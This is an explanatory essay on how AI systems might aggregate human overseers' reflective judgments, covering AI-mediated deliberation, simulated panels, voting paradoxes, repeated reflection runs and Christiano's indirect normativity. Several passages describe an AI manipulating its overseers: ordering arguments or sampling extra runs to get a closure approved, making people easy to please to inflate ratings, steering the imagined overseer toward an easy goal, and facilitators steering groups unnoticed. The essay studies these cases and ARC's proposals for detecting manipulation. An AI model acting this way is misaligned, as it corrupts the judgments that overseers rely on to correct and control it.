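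Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule then used these predicted rankings to select the statements that the members saw. The members ranked these statements and privately criticized the winner, and the AI wrote revised versions for them to rank again. The whole round took about 15 minutes.

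Tessler and colleagues compared the AI with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups in which one member acted as mediator, with a generous bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the AI would beat a professional.

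The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Members of another 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. Opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

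Members with minority opinions made up 29% of a group on average, and the statements gave their opinions at least proportional weight, 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

Tessler and colleagues then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. In three weekly sessions, separate small groups discussed the same nine questions. They found some evidence that opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no experts, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group that wrongly believed the drive to the city took ten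 minutes could get a clear and popular statement based on that mistake.

A group statement can also leave open what an AI should do. Every member of a clinic panel might endorse "Births should be as safe as possible, and the authority should honour its promises", and an AI would still not know whether to close the clinic. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement is useful to a group that has to live together, but less useful to an approval-directed agent that needs a rating for an action.

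Critics question whether the participants deliberated at all. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the participants couldn't interact directly. Flechtner argues that high ratings don't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or liked a tactful wording, and suggests measuring the Deliberative Reason Index. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), another critic, Volpe, objects that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation.

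*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a 2025 follow-up by the machine's builders, discusses a different weakness. It attributes most of the machine's success to the simulated election, which relies on predicting each member's ranking. Language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. If the model misreads a member's opinion, that member effectively loses part of their vote, even though everyone formally has one.

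Later experiments with AI facilitators in live chat have been less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real money between charities. Facilitation didn't significantly improve consensus in either of two studies, though participants consistently preferred it. They also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the facilitator had pushed the group towards particular outcomes. These facilitators worked differently from the Habermas Machine, but the result suggests that a designer can't rely on panel members to notice when an AI has steered them.

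### Leike's simulated panels

A panel takes weeks to convene and an AI may face questions about values every minute. In March 2023, Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment research at OpenAI, published a way around this. Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, set out four steps:

1. Collect questions about values, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.
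2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to find facts, and record everything. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences that shaped their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given their background.
4. For a new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, then combine their conclusions.

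Leike estimated that a reasonably representative panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, whereas a dollar would buy tens of hours of simulated discussion at 2023 prices. He imagined a ChatGPT button that users could press to object to an answer. This would start a simulated panel, and the user could read the debate or join in. He wanted real people to keep making the important decisions, with simulations as a cheap approximation for the rest.

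He considered several aggregation rules. The simulated people could talk until they found a compromise, or they could hold an ordinary vote, which tends to neglect a minority with strong feelings. Quadratic voting would give such a minority more influence. Each person gets a fixed number of credits, and casting *n* votes uses *n*² credits. Suppose three members of a clinic panel mildly favour closing the clinic and spend one credit each, while two strongly oppose closing it and spend nine each. The clinic stays open by six votes to three, although a simple majority would have closed it. In real elections people might secretly trade votes, but a designer can prevent simulated people from doing so.

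Leike acknowledged that if a simulated panel decides badly, people can read the debate but can't hold anyone responsible. He also noted that simulated people don't change their minds as real people do, and that making them smarter might change their values, as education often does. His panels would therefore represent people as they are now, and he would record new deliberations when real people's opinions changed. The proposal resembles coherent extrapolated volition but is more cautious, because it doesn't try to anticipate such changes.

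Researchers have since tried several parts of the idea. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes gathering public preferences on Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's statements, and training a model to follow the resulting "constitution". This brought in the public's views without simulating anyone. Other researchers fine-tuned language models to stand in for absent members of a group seeking consensus, aiming for the outcome the group would have reached with those members present.

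Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) went further in *Habermolt*, opening a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, writes opinions and ranks proposed group statements. Users can correct anything their agent has said for them, and a weekly email points out the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. By the time of the report, the site had hosted 140 deliberations. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing users about the topic, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view was influencing these opinions.

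The tests of simulated debate are discouraging too. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the survey records of people polled about the Korean reactors and had them debate in groups of six. The agents' opinions differed from the real panel's at the start. Debate then moved some models' totals by up to 18 points, while the real session had moved the panel's by a tenth of a point. All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the panel's verdict.

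Agents who never saw each other's contributions reached nearly the same positions as those who debated. When Jang and colleagues showed agents a counterargument labelled as their own earlier statement, between 81% and 93% switched sides. In every model, fewer switched when the counterargument was attributed to a fellow participant than when it had no source. This suggests the agents were mostly responding to themselves and not to each other, so a simulated panel may be closer to a single overseer than it appears from its transcript.

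Flechtner found a similar lack of real exchange in 1,980 simulations with five AI agents each. The agents were as respectful and well reasoned as human debaters, but they began with about a third of the human assemblies' diversity. With detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their Deliberative Reason Index rose by about 0.03, roughly 30% of the gain in human assemblies, and it fell on some ethically contested questions. In a small follow-up, giving the agents more varied outlooks, based on citizens' answers, raised their diversity above the human level but didn't improve the index.

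Neither Jang and colleagues nor Flechtner trained agents on recordings of people deliberating, which is central to Leike's proposal, so the proposal may work better than these tests suggest. For now, the evidence supports a more limited use. Jang and colleagues think simulated panels could bring out arguments for real people to consider. In the clinic example, simulated villagers would think of objections like Q and R, and people would vote.

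### When the reasons and the verdict disagree

Combining verdicts can cause trouble even if every member is real, well informed and perfectly logical. Suppose an authority's rules allow it to close the clinic only if the clinic is unsafe *and* women can reach the city in time. Three members consider both conditions:

| Member | Is the clinic unsafe? | Can women reach the city in time? | Close it? |
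|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority thinks the clinic is unsafe, and a majority thinks women can reach the city in time. Yet a majority rejects the closure that follows from these two answers. Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox.

The paradox is fairly common when opinions are scattered. In a group of three, it arises only when one member answers yes/yes, one yes/no and one no/yes. This happens in six of the 64 possible patterns of answers, so if each member is equally likely to give any of the four combinations, the probability is about 9%. In very large groups it approaches 25%.

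The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can remove the problem entirely if it meets three conditions. The rule must accept any opinions that are logically consistent for each member, give all members equal weight, and settle every proposition in the same way, based only on what members think about that proposition. No such rule can guarantee complete and consistent group answers when the group judges two claims and whether both are true.

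A designer therefore has to give something up, because the same panel opinions lead to different outcomes depending on what the AI asks. If it asks about the two conditions and works out the verdict, the clinic closes. If it asks only whether to close the clinic, the clinic stays open.

Asking about the conditions gives the AI reasons it can apply to later cases. If the road improves, for instance, Ben will change his answer and the panel will favour closure, which an AI that recorded only "reject" could not have predicted. But it also gives members a motive to misreport their reasons. Ben wants the clinic to stay open, so he can falsely say it is safe. A majority will then say the clinic is safe, and it will stay open. Asking only for the verdict gives Ben no reason to lie, but the panel then cannot explain its verdict, because a majority rejects each possible ground for keeping the clinic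 open.

Discussion sometimes resolves the paradox. If Carol shows Ben the plans for the ambulance base, he may accept that women will arrive in time, and he and Anna will then outvote her. But discussion can also hide the paradox, because Ben and Carol may agree to reject the closure without discovering that their reasons are incompatible.

### Whom the panel speaks for

An overseer who asks an AI for help with an angry email doesn't expect a panel of strangers to decide whether to send it. The panel might decide more wisely, but it would not be giving the overseer's own judgment. For this reason, Leike separates two tasks. An individual's AI should suit that individual, while society has to decide together what any AI may be used for and how it behaves by default. He intends his simulated panels only for the second task.

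The clinic is harder to classify, because the AI may have only one user while hundreds of other people have to live with the decision. A parliament of copies of the user would leave the village without a vote, while a panel of villagers would represent the people affected but the AI would stop following its user. If the panel advises and the user decides, the AI stays loyal to its user, who may then ignore the panel. Lazar and Manuali (2024) would object to having an AI simulate the village and treat the result as a public decision, because they argue in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* that language models should not automate formal democratic decisions.

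If there is a panel, its membership can determine the verdict. Suppose villagers feel the broken promise twice as strongly as the original overseer, giving R a weight of −4, and outsiders don't care about it. In the standard order, a villager's tally ends at −4 and an outsider's ends at +4.5, since only P and Q count for the outsider. Regardless of what members say in the meeting, a panel of five keeps the clinic open if it has three villagers and closes it if it has two.

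Someone must decide whom to draw the members from, so even a random draw may not be neutral. If the village has 1% of the region's population, a random regional panel of 12 will include no villagers 89% of the time (0.99¹²). Drawing only from the village excludes the taxpayers who fund the clinic, and expectant mothers in the next valley who may want the money spent there instead. Reserving seats for villagers is a sensible compromise, but whoever sets the number of reserved seats can then decide the outcome.

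Letting people choose whether to take part also introduces bias, since those who join may care more or have more time than the rest. On Habermolt, the agents decide which deliberations they know enough to join.

Leike would match simulated members to the proportions of people alive today, but he worried that this could reproduce existing inequalities of power. He also suggested that designers change the membership and rerun the deliberation to see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, it matters less who picked the members. In the clinic case the verdict would change, so the designer would have to defend the choice of members openly. At the very least, the AI that asked to close the clinic should have no part in choosing them.

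## When repeated runs give different verdicts

Leike suggested rerunning a deliberation with different members to see whether the verdict changes. A designer can also learn from rerunning it with nothing changed. A run is one complete reflection, real or imagined. The same overseer, starting from the same state and following the same procedure, may approve the clinic's closure in one run and reject it in the next. An AI that follows its overseer's judgment on reflection would then have two conflicting judgments to follow.

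### Where the differences come from

So far the clinic's overseer has been predictable, because the three arguments, their order and the habit of halving together determine the final tally. A real procedure leaves much more to chance. An instruction to spend three weeks on the case doesn't determine which page the overseer opens first, or whether it rains on the day they visit the village. Some of these chance details affect the verdict directly, as when a tired overseer misreads a journey time.

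Chance affects the verdict more when an early event shapes later ones. In one run, the overseer happens to meet the village midwife on the first day, and she introduces them to several mothers. In another, they first meet a statistician from the city hospital, who sends them studies to read. The overseer could eventually talk to the same people and read the same papers in both runs, but by the second week they are asking different questions in each. This is path dependence, meaning that the verdict depends on the order of events as well as on what the overseer learned.

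In ordinary life, people's values often depend on what they happen to encounter. Carlsmith imagines someone who meets Suzy, a lover of the Stoics who is into cryptocurrency and about to start a medical residency. This person moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and begins spending time with libertarians. Carlsmith worries that idealization might work similarly, so that two versions of him who had learned exactly the same things in a different order would end up with very different values. In his reply to Carlsmith, Christiano says that a human isn't a single coherent entity, so different ways of improving one could strike different balances between their competing desires.

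A designer can make every run identical by specifying every detail, including the weather. The runs then agree, but their verdict depends on arbitrary choices, such as which weather the designer picked.

### The same question a week later

The closest researchers can come to rerunning a person's reflection from the same starting point is to ask them the same moral question again days later. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by causing one death. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale, from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it". They rated the same acts again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories seem less familiar. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from favouring the act to opposing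 it or the reverse. The share that crossed ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six judgments.

Participants who changed a judgment after a week might have had good reasons. The second part of *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* brought 241 participants back for a third round. Someone who has found a better argument should keep their new view, but people who had reversed a judgment once had about five times the odds of doing so again. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. The rest may have come from mood, tiredness or careless answering, which the experiment could not tell apart.

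Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, a decision closer to one that an AI might face. The studies repeated the same choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 30 people in one study and 82 in the other. In the larger study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs of patients where nearly everyone agreed. Across the two studies, participants departed from their usual answer on controversial pairs about 10% to 18% of the time. Misclicks don't explain this, because the larger study asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases.

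In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues analysed data from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated choice 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some participants relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI should ignore the change, or working out what mattered to them, in which case the AI should follow it. Keswani and colleagues found that the choices alone could not show which. An AI trained on such data still has to follow the earlier answer, the later one, an average of the two, or something else.

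Participants in the larger kidney study typically spent six or seven seconds on a controversial pair, whereas Christiano gives Hugh a few hours. More time might smooth out passing moods, but it would also allow more path dependence. The participants also had a day or more between sessions, while two runs of a reflection procedure begin with the same person on the same morning. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often runs would disagree. They are better evidence about which questions would be affected, since people's answers wavered mostly where the considerations were finely balanced. Those are also the questions on which an AI most needs its overseer's reflection.

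### Six runs of the clinic question

Suppose the clinic's reflection procedure leaves the order of the arguments to chance. Three arguments can come in six orders, so there are six possible runs:

| Order | Tally after each argument | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | +6, +4.5, +3.5 | Approve |
| P, R, Q | +6, +5, +3.5 | Approve |
| Q, P, R | −3, 0, −2 | Reject |
| Q, R, P | −3, −5, −2 | Reject |
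| R, Q, P | −2, −5, −2 | Reject |
| R, P, Q | −2, +1, −0.5 | Reject |

Four of the six runs reject the closure. But the average final tally is

(3.5 + 3.5 − 2 − 2 − 2 − 0.5) / 6 ≈ +0.08

Christiano's approval-directed agent takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Hugh uses the final tally as his rating and rates keeping the clinic open at zero, the agent closes the clinic because the two strong approvals outweigh the four milder rejections. It does this even though Hugh would probably reject the closure.

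### Rules for a split result

Here are five aggregation rules for the six runs, with keeping the clinic open again rated at zero:

| Rule | What happens to the clinic | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of runs | Stays open, by four to two | A faint verdict counts as much as a strong one |
| Mean rating | Closes, at +0.08 | A rating means the same thing in every run |
| Unanimity | Stays open, since four runs object | Closing wrongly is worse than wrongly doing nothing |
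| Worst verdict | Stays open, since closure scores −2 in some runs | Any run might be the one that is right |
| Act only where the runs agree | Stays open for now, with no verdict | A split means that the question isn't settled |

Averaging is easier to defend across runs than across several people, because the same overseer gave all the ratings. But the result here depends on the choice of rating scale, which has little to do with the clinic. If the scale stops at 3 in either direction, the two approvals count as +3 each, the mean becomes −0.08, and the clinic stays open. It also stays open if the overseer gives 1 to the better option and 0 to the other, because closing then averages one third and not closing averages two thirds.

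The mean also depends on how likely each order is. If the overseer grew up in the village, the promise may come to mind first in half of the runs. If P and Q each come first in a quarter of the runs, and the other two arguments follow in random order, the mean falls to −0.25. The true frequencies depend on how the overseer's mind works, and an AI might estimate them slightly wrong.

Real reflections could unfold in far more than six ways, so an AI would have to sample them. In the clinic example, a single random run ends in approval of the closure one time in three, while a majority of 11 random runs do so only about 12% of the time. A majority vote is therefore fairly dependable with a modest number of runs. The mean needs far more, because the final tallies typically lie about 2.5 from their average, which is only 0.08 above zero. An AI would need roughly 3,500 runs to be reasonably confident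 that the mean was positive, and judging its sign from 50 runs would be little better than tossing a coin.

The majority rule has the opposite fault, since it would let four runs that foresee little harm outvote two that foresee a disaster. Unanimity and the worst-verdict rule guard against that, but both depend on how the AI treats doing nothing. If someone asks the six runs whether the clinic should stay open, instead of whether it should close, the runs again fail to agree because two object. The worst-verdict rule can even reverse its result. Suppose each run rates keeping the clinic open as the exact opposite of closing it, so a run that gives closing +3.5 gives staying open −3.5. The worst rating for closing is then −2 and the worst for staying open is −3.5, so the rule favors closing the clinic.

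Giving every run a veto is also risky when there are many runs. Even if only one run in a hundred goes wrong because of an accident, such as the coffee spilled on the keyboard in Leake's plan, 500 runs will almost certainly include at least one failure.

If the AI acts only where the runs agree, a split means it has no verdict yet, whereas a unanimity rule treats a split as a refusal. The AI can then look for an action that would be approved in every run, such as telephoning the health authority. It can also take the question back to the real overseer and explain why the runs disagreed. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition treats disagreement between people in much the same way. The designer still has to say how much agreement is enough, and waiting does harm if births really are safer in the city.

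That explanation of why the runs disagreed may be more useful than any of the five rules. Both approvals come from the runs in which P arrives first, so the disagreement reveals the overseer's habit of halving. Without that habit, the overseer would approve in every order, which is the opposite of what most runs recommend. Repeating a reflection averages out chance variation but not a bias that is present in every run.

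### The paperclip advertisement

Disagreement between runs can also reveal that someone has tampered with one of them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the ARC report that contains the chain of delegates, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) hoped to use such disagreement to detect manipulation too subtle for the victim to notice. They imagined a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible and very carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a person decides that paperclips are great and spends their time making them. Looking back over those five years, they find nothing wrong. An AI that relied on their considered verdict would have no reason to warn them about the advertisement.

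ARC's proposed defence compares that person with others they might have become:

1. Before watching, the person could have seen any of many advertisements. They don't know how advertisements affect their values, so they don't much mind which one they see.
2. They would therefore be equally willing to hand their decisions to any of the future selves who saw different ones.
3. The AI predicts what each of these selves would conclude. Almost all of them think that a world devoted to paperclips would be pretty bad.
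4. Only the self who saw the marketer's advertisement disagrees, so the AI distrusts that conclusion.

The AI doesn't have to know how the advertisement works, or even that anyone intended it to manipulate. The method relies on manipulation being rare, because a message that reliably produces one strange conclusion is hard to find, and someone has to search for it. Christiano and colleagues called this their best current guess and expected a formal version to need much more work. The AI has to predict what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently, and they were unsure whether an AI could do this. It would also need to reason about the marketer's options roughly as well as the marketer can.

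In the clinic case, an AI that aims for the closure can get it approved by presenting P first. The overseer would presumably have accepted any order beforehand, and four of the six orders end in rejection, so the approval looks suspicious. But four out of six is much weaker evidence than "almost all", and an honest official who happened to begin with P would look equally suspicious.

A run can also differ from the others because its verdict is the correct one. Suppose the overseer finds the plans for the ambulance base in only one run out of twenty, and so reaches a different verdict in that run. ARC's method can allow for this because it compares only the possible selves that the overseer finds equally acceptable beforehand, and most overseers would rather trust a self who has read the plans. This works when people can recognize useful information before they have it. An overseer who can't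 tell whether the egoist novel would enlighten or mislead them has no such preference, and if few of their possible selves read it, the AI will distrust those who did.

### When the majority is wrong

Christiano and colleagues gave a counterexample to their own method, based on their worry that people who breathe slightly unfamiliar air might slowly lose their judgment. If an AI imagines many possible atmospheres, the normal one may be exceptional, because people would eventually go crazy in most of the others. If nobody can see the problem beforehand, all of these futures look equally acceptable. The AI would then find a few sane selves and a large majority of deranged ones, and conclude that the majority had reflected correctly.

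The comparison goes wrong because it doesn't show why a result is unusual. Ordinary air gives an unusual result because human reasoning depends on it, whereas the advertisement gives one because a manipulator chose it. To fix this, ARC starts by presuming that the majority is right but lets arguments overturn that presumption. A good argument for ordinary air is that it is closest to the conditions humans are adapted to. An AI could use this argument without understanding what the other atmospheres do to people. Christiano and colleagues deliberately did not favour whatever would have happened anyway, because a manipulator may already have arranged it.

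Familiar air is a sensible choice for the overseer's hypothetical reflection, but familiarity is a weaker guide to the order of arguments, because humans are not adapted to any particular order. The overseer may be used to hearing the official proposal first, and in the clinic example that order leads to approval.

The runs can also all agree and be wrong. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea that takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. Comparing runs would not reveal the problem, because every run would be affected. One of his readers suggested sending copies into a locked room to explore a risky line of thought, and reading their conclusions only if they passed a lie-detector test in which they denied having met a dangerous idea. The test might catch a copy that was hiding something, but a copy that the idea had sincerely converted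 would pass.

### Whether long reflections converge

This problem matters more if runs often reach different verdicts. Optimists can point out that many moral disagreements rest on factual ones. For example, two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. If longer reflection removes factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, more runs should agree.

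*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches how the arrival of very capable AI might go, is more sceptical. It compares reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together whichever directions they take, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have carried them far apart. On this view, people may agree now only because nobody has reflected for very long. Advanced AI could extend reflection enormously, since each person could have billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years.

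Forethought also argues that agreement on principles would not be enough. Two people who both became classical utilitarians, who think the best outcome is the one with the most happiness overall, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Forethought calls such open questions "free parameters". If there is a moral truth independent of what anyone thinks, careful people may all find the same answers, though the truth might seem so alien that they would not want to act on it. If values instead depend on each person's own idealized judgment, Forethought sees no reason for everyone to reach the same answers, and compares such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

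The reflection procedure also has free parameters, which correcting factual and logical mistakes does not settle. Someone has to decide how much weight to give intuitions against simple principles, how to resolve inconsistent preferences, and how far the result may stray from the original views.

Forethought mainly considers different people, who start with different intuitions and may prefer different ways of reflecting. Runs of one overseer's reflection share a starting point and a procedure, so they should diverge less. Carlsmith considers this an empirical question, but he guesses that individual people are fairly sensitive to where they start, which gives little reason to expect their reflections to be robust.

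Forethought's test is also very demanding, because it requires people to agree on a future that achieves most of what is possible. Forethought considers this a narrow target that small differences in values would miss. Approving or rejecting one action requires much less agreement. Two runs might disagree about what happiness is and still both want the village's mothers to survive, because health is useful on nearly any view of what matters. This supports Christiano's decision to have Hugh rate actions rather than whole futures. Rating actions helps less when runs disagree about how to weigh a promise against a risk, as in the clinic example.

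When views don't converge, Forethought is more hopeful about compromise. In one of its examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about littering, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. The versions of the overseer in different runs could in principle make similar trades across several decisions. Those who feel strongly about safe births might get their way on the clinic, and the others on something they care about more. But these imagined versions never meet, so the AI would have to work out the bargain for them, and it may have its own interest in the terms.

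### Living with the disagreement

Carlsmith responds by tolerating some indeterminacy. Many useful ideas have vague boundaries, and some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair makes the difference. His possible selves may still agree on easy questions, such as whether to eat bricks. The closure of the clinic would then be a borderline case, with no definite answer about what the overseer would approve of on reflection.

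A philosopher can reasonably say that about a concept, but the AI still has to either close the clinic or leave it open. If either choice is acceptable whenever the runs split, the AI gets to decide those cases itself. An AI that wants the clinic closed would then gain from finding a few more runs that end in approval.

One argument for following reflection, even without knowing whether it converges, is that a person has nothing to lose. If it converges, anyone who keeps their present convictions misses the answer. If it doesn't, all the possible results are on the same footing, so following one of them loses nothing. A participant in the online debate about Carlsmith's essay thought this wager made sense only for people whose values are still unformed, not for those with firm convictions. In the clinic case, for example, an overseer with no settled view of promises may be content with whichever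 run comes up. But an overseer who is sure that the village must get what it was promised does lose something if the AI closes the clinic because a random run happened to begin with P.

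## Carrying out the reflection or only predicting it

If each run of the clinic question takes three hours, six runs take 18, and an overseer starting the second run would still remember the first. An AI that compares runs therefore has to imagine most of them. Christiano's rule permits this because it refers to the rating Hugh *would* give, whether or not he gives it. But Arthur then acts on a predicted verdict, which can be wrong.

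### Who does the thinking

The overseer could actually reflect on every question. If an AI brings 1,000 questions a day and each takes three hours, this would require 3,000 hours a day, or 375 people working eight hours each. The overseer could instead reflect on one question in twenty and let the AI predict the other verdicts, which would cut the time spent reflecting to 150 hours a day.

A computer could also simulate the overseer in detail, going through the reflection step by step. In the clinic example, the simulation would take the three arguments one at a time and end at −0.5. Predicting the verdict without going through the steps takes the least work. An AI might notice that this overseer has refused eight of the last ten closures and estimate an 80% chance of another refusal. Both methods point to rejection here. If the simulation goes wrong, someone can at least look for the faulty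 step, but the prediction has no steps to inspect.

Simulating a person raises a moral problem, because a sufficiently detailed simulation may itself be a person. In that case, Leake's QACI plan would create someone for every simulated day and switch them off when it ended. A critic suggested saving these people to disk so that they could live in the utopia afterwards, and Leake agreed.

### Christiano's 2012 definition

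Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, based an AI's goal on a reflection that nobody could ever carry out. The definition works like this:

1. Researchers record a person's brain, including what goes in and what comes out.
2. The definition picks out the simplest mathematical model that fits the recordings. Call this model H. Nobody has to find it, just as "the smallest prime number with a trillion digits" picks out a number that nobody has found.
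3. The definition imagines H at the terminal of a computer with unlimited memory and speed.
4. H uses the computer for as long as they like. Christiano expected H to start by creating pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues, and then to work out what should happen in the world.
5. H outputs a single number, U.
6. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

An AI can affect the number U even though a mathematical definition has already fixed it. H's computer is powerful enough to simulate the AI, and H can make U depend on what the simulated AI does. The real AI knows that the simulated one will decide as it does, so it has a reason to act in ways H would reward.

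The AI reasons about the result of the reflection without ever carrying it out, much as a person can tell that the product of two long odd numbers is odd without multiplying them. If it expects H to hate torture, it can conclude that torturing people would lower U. Christiano hoped that an AI as clever as people could reason about H at least as well as they do.

Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal to meet the "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause a disaster. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

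Nobody is there to correct small accidents, so if H types a command that never finishes, the reflection produces no number. Christiano suggested a safeguard that lets H run any command taking less than, say, a million years without risking a crash. He could not put a limit on every command, because H may eventually need programs that take longer than any fixed limit.

The second step also had problems, which Christiano had described the year before in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011). If the universe follows short and exact laws, the simplest description of a person's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe, which reveals nothing about the person in particular. And if someone with far more computing power is simulating the person, the simulator could control what the recordings show without the person noticing.

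### What the critics said

One critic in the online discussion worried that the AI could influence H, the imagined person who sets its goal. If H's verdict depends on what the AI does, the AI might act in a way that leads H to set an easily achieved goal. The critic thought this was a strong argument against the whole approach. Another participant proposed isolating the reflection, so that H receives nothing from the AI and never simulates it.

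Christiano preferred to let H simulate the AI, because H could then steer it in detail, for instance by rewarding it for replacing itself with a different sort of agent. He added that H could watch the AI reasoning about H before deciding on the number. This helps only if H can follow the AI's reasoning, though H, unlike any real overseer, has unlimited time to try.

The same critic doubted that the AI could work out anything about U. Suppose the designers store the brain recordings only as a hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition could have the imagined computer recover the recordings by trying every possibility. The definition would still refer to the same person, and people could still be confident that this person would hate torture. But an AI with only the definition could not reach that conclusion, so the AI may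 be unable to reason about U even when humans can.

Real designers would not hide the recordings, though an early AI might find raw brain scans almost as hard to interpret. Christiano replied that the AI need not interpret them, because it could notice that people are good at predicting one another and then use their methods or ask them. The critic wondered what it could ask, given that nobody had formally defined words like "torture". That part of the objection is weaker now, since today's language models can describe what people think of torture. It is less clear how an AI would connect such descriptions to a number defined by brain scans and an imaginary computer. Another reader feared that an AI unable to estimate U by reasoning might use up every resource it could reach trying to calculate it.

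Other critics thought H might be unfit to judge. One asked Christiano to imagine that someone had kidnapped him and shut him in a box for the rest of his life to make him answer a moral question with an obvious answer, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years he might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Entertainment could distract him from the question or change his values. If the experiment ended as soon as he answered, he would think mostly about his own death.

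Christiano answered that H, unlike a prisoner in a box, would have unlimited computing power to make life pleasant. But he conceded that anyone with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realize that their situation was hypothetical. He expected his own views on the moral importance of hypothetical people to change at that point. Another critic asked what would happen if people's real values were largely selfish. The imagined people might then direct the AI to serve them instead of the living people who built it.

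### Why he changed the design

By 2021, Christiano had moved to the chain of delegates, in which each day's person hands over to a successor. When the critic who had used the hash example asked why, Christiano said that, as the critic had pointed out at the time, it was unclear whether an AI capable of acquiring power could reason about the 2012 definition. A lesser reason was that H's situation would be so unlike that of real people that H might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions.

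The new design relies on predictions that should be easier for the AI. Some are simple predictions about people, and the others are predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway. The delegates live in the real world, and their AI protects them. Ideally they could not tell from their lives that they are only imaginary. Christiano wanted to avoid a delegate reasoning that their own AI would never really bring about a world like theirs, so they must be one of the people choosing the AI's goal.

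The critic replied that the chain might pass through very unlikely futures, which an AI doesn't need to predict well to gain power. Christiano said he wanted delegates who closely resemble the people who will actually exist, partly because strange ones would be hard to predict.

The change also affected who judges the result. Suppose an AI can spend the next ten years either earning money for the village or making the villagers easy to please. If the villagers in each future rate their own lives, they might give the first future a 6 and the second a 10, so the AI makes them easy to please. Christiano and colleagues instead have people in one possible future rate a different future, which they learn about by asking the AI for its predictions. These judges might give the first future a 7 and the second a 2, so the AI earns the money.

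This works only if the judges can understand the future they are rating. If it is full of unfamiliar technologies and customs, they may rely on how happy its inhabitants seem or on reports the inhabitants have written. The inhabitants' opinions then determine the score, and the AI again has a reason to manipulate them. Christiano and colleagues also noted that a judge may not want the same things as the people whose future they are judging.

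Christiano mentioned a stranger problem in his exchange with the critic. Suppose a delegate grows wiser and realizes the AI made a mistake years ago. If the delegate says so, the AI will choose a different action at the start, and the delegate will never exist. A selfish delegate would therefore say everything had gone well. Christiano didn't know how to handle this, though he thought such problems were worse for many rival proposals.

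### Predicting real people

Researchers can now test how well an AI predicts an individual's judgments, which nobody could do in 2012. They do this by building digital twins, which are AI models set up to answer as a particular person would. Some researchers already use simulated people to assess policy. For example, *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults with different skills would evaluate Canada's national AI strategy.

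The best-known test is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people, built a simulation of each, and had the simulations answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. According to *Conditional Endorsement*, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

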